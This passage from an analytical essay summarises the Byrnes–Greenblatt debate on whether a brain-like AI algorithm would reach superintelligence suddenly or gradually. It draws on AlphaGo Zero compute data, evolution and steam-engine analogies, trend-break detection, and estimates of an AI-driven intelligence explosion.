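Byrnes can't think of anything that would keep a new algorithm from reaching superintelligence after hundreds of person-years of work, once it already looks like an early AGI. Greenblatt answers that the obstacle is efficiency. Getting from 1,000 lifetimes of compute to one takes many separate improvements, and he doubts that the neuroscience literature would supply them all at once. He adds that a simple core doesn't guarantee quick development. A 30-page guide could explain much of how LLMs work, yet it took years of research to make them as good as they are.

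They also disagree about imitation. LLMs learn human skills by copying human text, which makes them useful early. Byrnes expects a brain-like system to learn from scratch, so most of the effort would come before it was useful. He thinks forcing it to imitate would hurt, because a learner that copies people automatically can't first work out what they meant.

Greenblatt thinks this misdescribes what LLMs learn, since training on miscellaneous code also makes them better at very different tasks. People learn from other people's behaviour too, and an early brain-like system could learn from far more of it than any person sees. Byrnes accepts that learning to predict others is useful and objects only to reflexive copying, so the two disagree less than it first appears. If prediction from human data helps a weak version of the algorithm become useful, the early products Greenblatt expects are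 plausible, whatever the training is called.

### Evolution, engines and Go

Another commenter on the essay supports Greenblatt with an argument from evolution. Natural selection keeps changes that help an animal now, not changes that will help only once twenty parts are in place. So if the brain's algorithm combines many innovations, most of them were probably useful on their own. This is good evidence that partial versions of the algorithm can do something. But one innovation might provide most of the value, and a small advantage for an animal may be worth nothing to a company. Byrnes says the brain's other methods, such as learning from reward errors, are already in use in AI, and the cortex is the missing part.

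Engineers may also need fewer steps than evolution did, because a larger network mainly needs more chips, while a larger brain also needed more blood vessels. If Zador is right that the mouse's brain already has every principle the human brain uses, someone with a working mouse-sized learner could enlarge it a thousandfold for an amount that large companies already spend. There would be an early warning in that case, because a machine that learned as well as a mouse would be very valuable to robot makers, but the warning might be short.

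A third commenter compares the problem to copying a steam engine. Engineers invented it through a series of cruder machines that each worked, but someone copying a modern engine piece by piece may not get it to run until the last piece is in place. This is the best reason to think that reverse-engineering the brain could bring sudden gains even though evolution was gradual. It applies only if people copy the brain closely. The ideas that AI has taken from the brain so far, such as connecting each unit to a small patch of an image, worked without the rest of the brain's design. Inefficient engines can also be worth building. For example, mine owners bought Newcomen's early steam engines.

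DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go from scratch by playing itself. Between hours 15 and 40 of one training run, its rating rose from about 2,400, roughly that of the thousandth-best human, to about 4,000, somewhat above the best. By hour 40 it had used less than three times as much computation as at hour 15, which supports Byrnes's view. Greenblatt thinks that a single run exaggerates the speed, partly because the best network for a short run is smaller than the best one for a long run. He estimates that going from a skilled player to a strongly superhuman one would take 30 to 300 times as much compute if developers chose the right network at each stage. The field of computer Go took many years to get through the human range.

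Whether a 300-fold increase in compute would take long depends on how much the first skilled system costs to train. If that system needed one lifetime's compute, training it would cost about $1 million at Grok 4's cost per FLOP. Using 300 times more compute would cost $300 million, which a large company could pay at once. If the first system needed 1,000 lifetimes, it would cost about $1 billion, and the next step would cost $300 billion. So the two views differ most over how much compute the first impressive system will use, and the Go example doesn't resolve that disagreement.

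Byrnes compares LLMs to the Go programs that came before AlphaGo, and the new paradigm he expects to AlphaGo and its successors. Greenblatt replies that this comparison implies a world in which LLMs already do a large share of human work, and the new system then takes a year or two and vast computing resources to surpass the best people. That transition would be fast, but a small team couldn't carry it out.

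### What people could see beforehand

The gradual view is easier to test. If it is right, companies would sell or use expensive brain-like systems that beat LLMs at a few tasks, and successive versions would need less compute. Investment would rise with each success. New methods would also appear inside LLM products, as reasoning did. Greenblatt expects the transition to take only six months to a few years, with some chance of about a decade.

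On Byrnes's view, the earlier work would look unimportant, with researchers publishing small demonstrations, perhaps in games, that had no commercial use. Spending on the approach might stay tiny until it suddenly worked. Byrnes also predicts that LLMs will never found and run a large company without help, whatever their developers add. This is the easiest of his claims to disprove.

An absence of impressive brain-like systems is weak evidence for any view, because it fits both Byrnes's view and a world in which nobody is close to the algorithm. Finding a partly successful system that needs a lot of compute would be strong evidence for the gradual view.

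A sharp change in the overall trend would be easier to detect. On simulated data, Ho and colleagues could detect a doubling in the speed of progress within two to three months, though their method raised a false alarm in 38% of the tests where nothing had changed. On real benchmark scores, they found that the speed of progress almost doubled in April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 points a year, a few months before the first reasoning models came out. Those models were a substantial change in method, and they steepened the trend without causing a sudden jump. But this kind of monitoring works only for systems that somebody has tested, and a small team's first success might go untested.

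### If AI does the research

Both forecasts would change if AI systems did most AI research. Economists and forecasters often describe the effect with a number r, defined so that doubling all the research done so far multiplies compute efficiency by 2^r. Progress can keep accelerating if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1. Published estimates fall on both sides of 1. Davidson and Houlden give about a 60% chance that such a software intelligence explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years.

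Brain-level efficiency may not arrive suddenly if new algorithms depend on scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which better algorithms help only if there is enough training compute to use them. Automated researchers might then find excellent algorithms but have to wait for more chips. Epoch AI's reviewer thinks this makes an explosion less likely, but still gives about a 15% chance of five orders of magnitude of software progress in a year, which would be more than enough to close a 500-fold gap.

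The same paper offers another explanation for the pattern. Developers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they kept buying more chips. A large population of AI researchers with a fixed supply of chips would have a strong reason to look for algorithms that work well with little compute. Experiments at 10^22 FLOP also use little enough compute to run in large numbers.

Data may be less of an obstacle than it looks. Patel and Han, crediting Greenblatt, note that many improvements in training data came from trying a selection and seeing how the model performed, which automated researchers could do. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that data shortages would slow an intelligence explosion but not stop it.

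On Greenblatt's view, automated research would shorten the period in which the new systems are useful but expensive, perhaps from years to months. On Byrnes's view, automated research matters less before the discovery, since he expects LLMs to be little more than helpful tools. After the discovery, the new systems could do their own remaining development. A thousand copies working at human speed could do 30 person-years of work in 11 days if the work divided neatly, but it probably wouldn't, because researchers have to see the result of one experiment before they choose the next. If the work needed ten full training runs in sequence, and each took the two weeks that Byrnes predicts, it would take at least twenty weeks.
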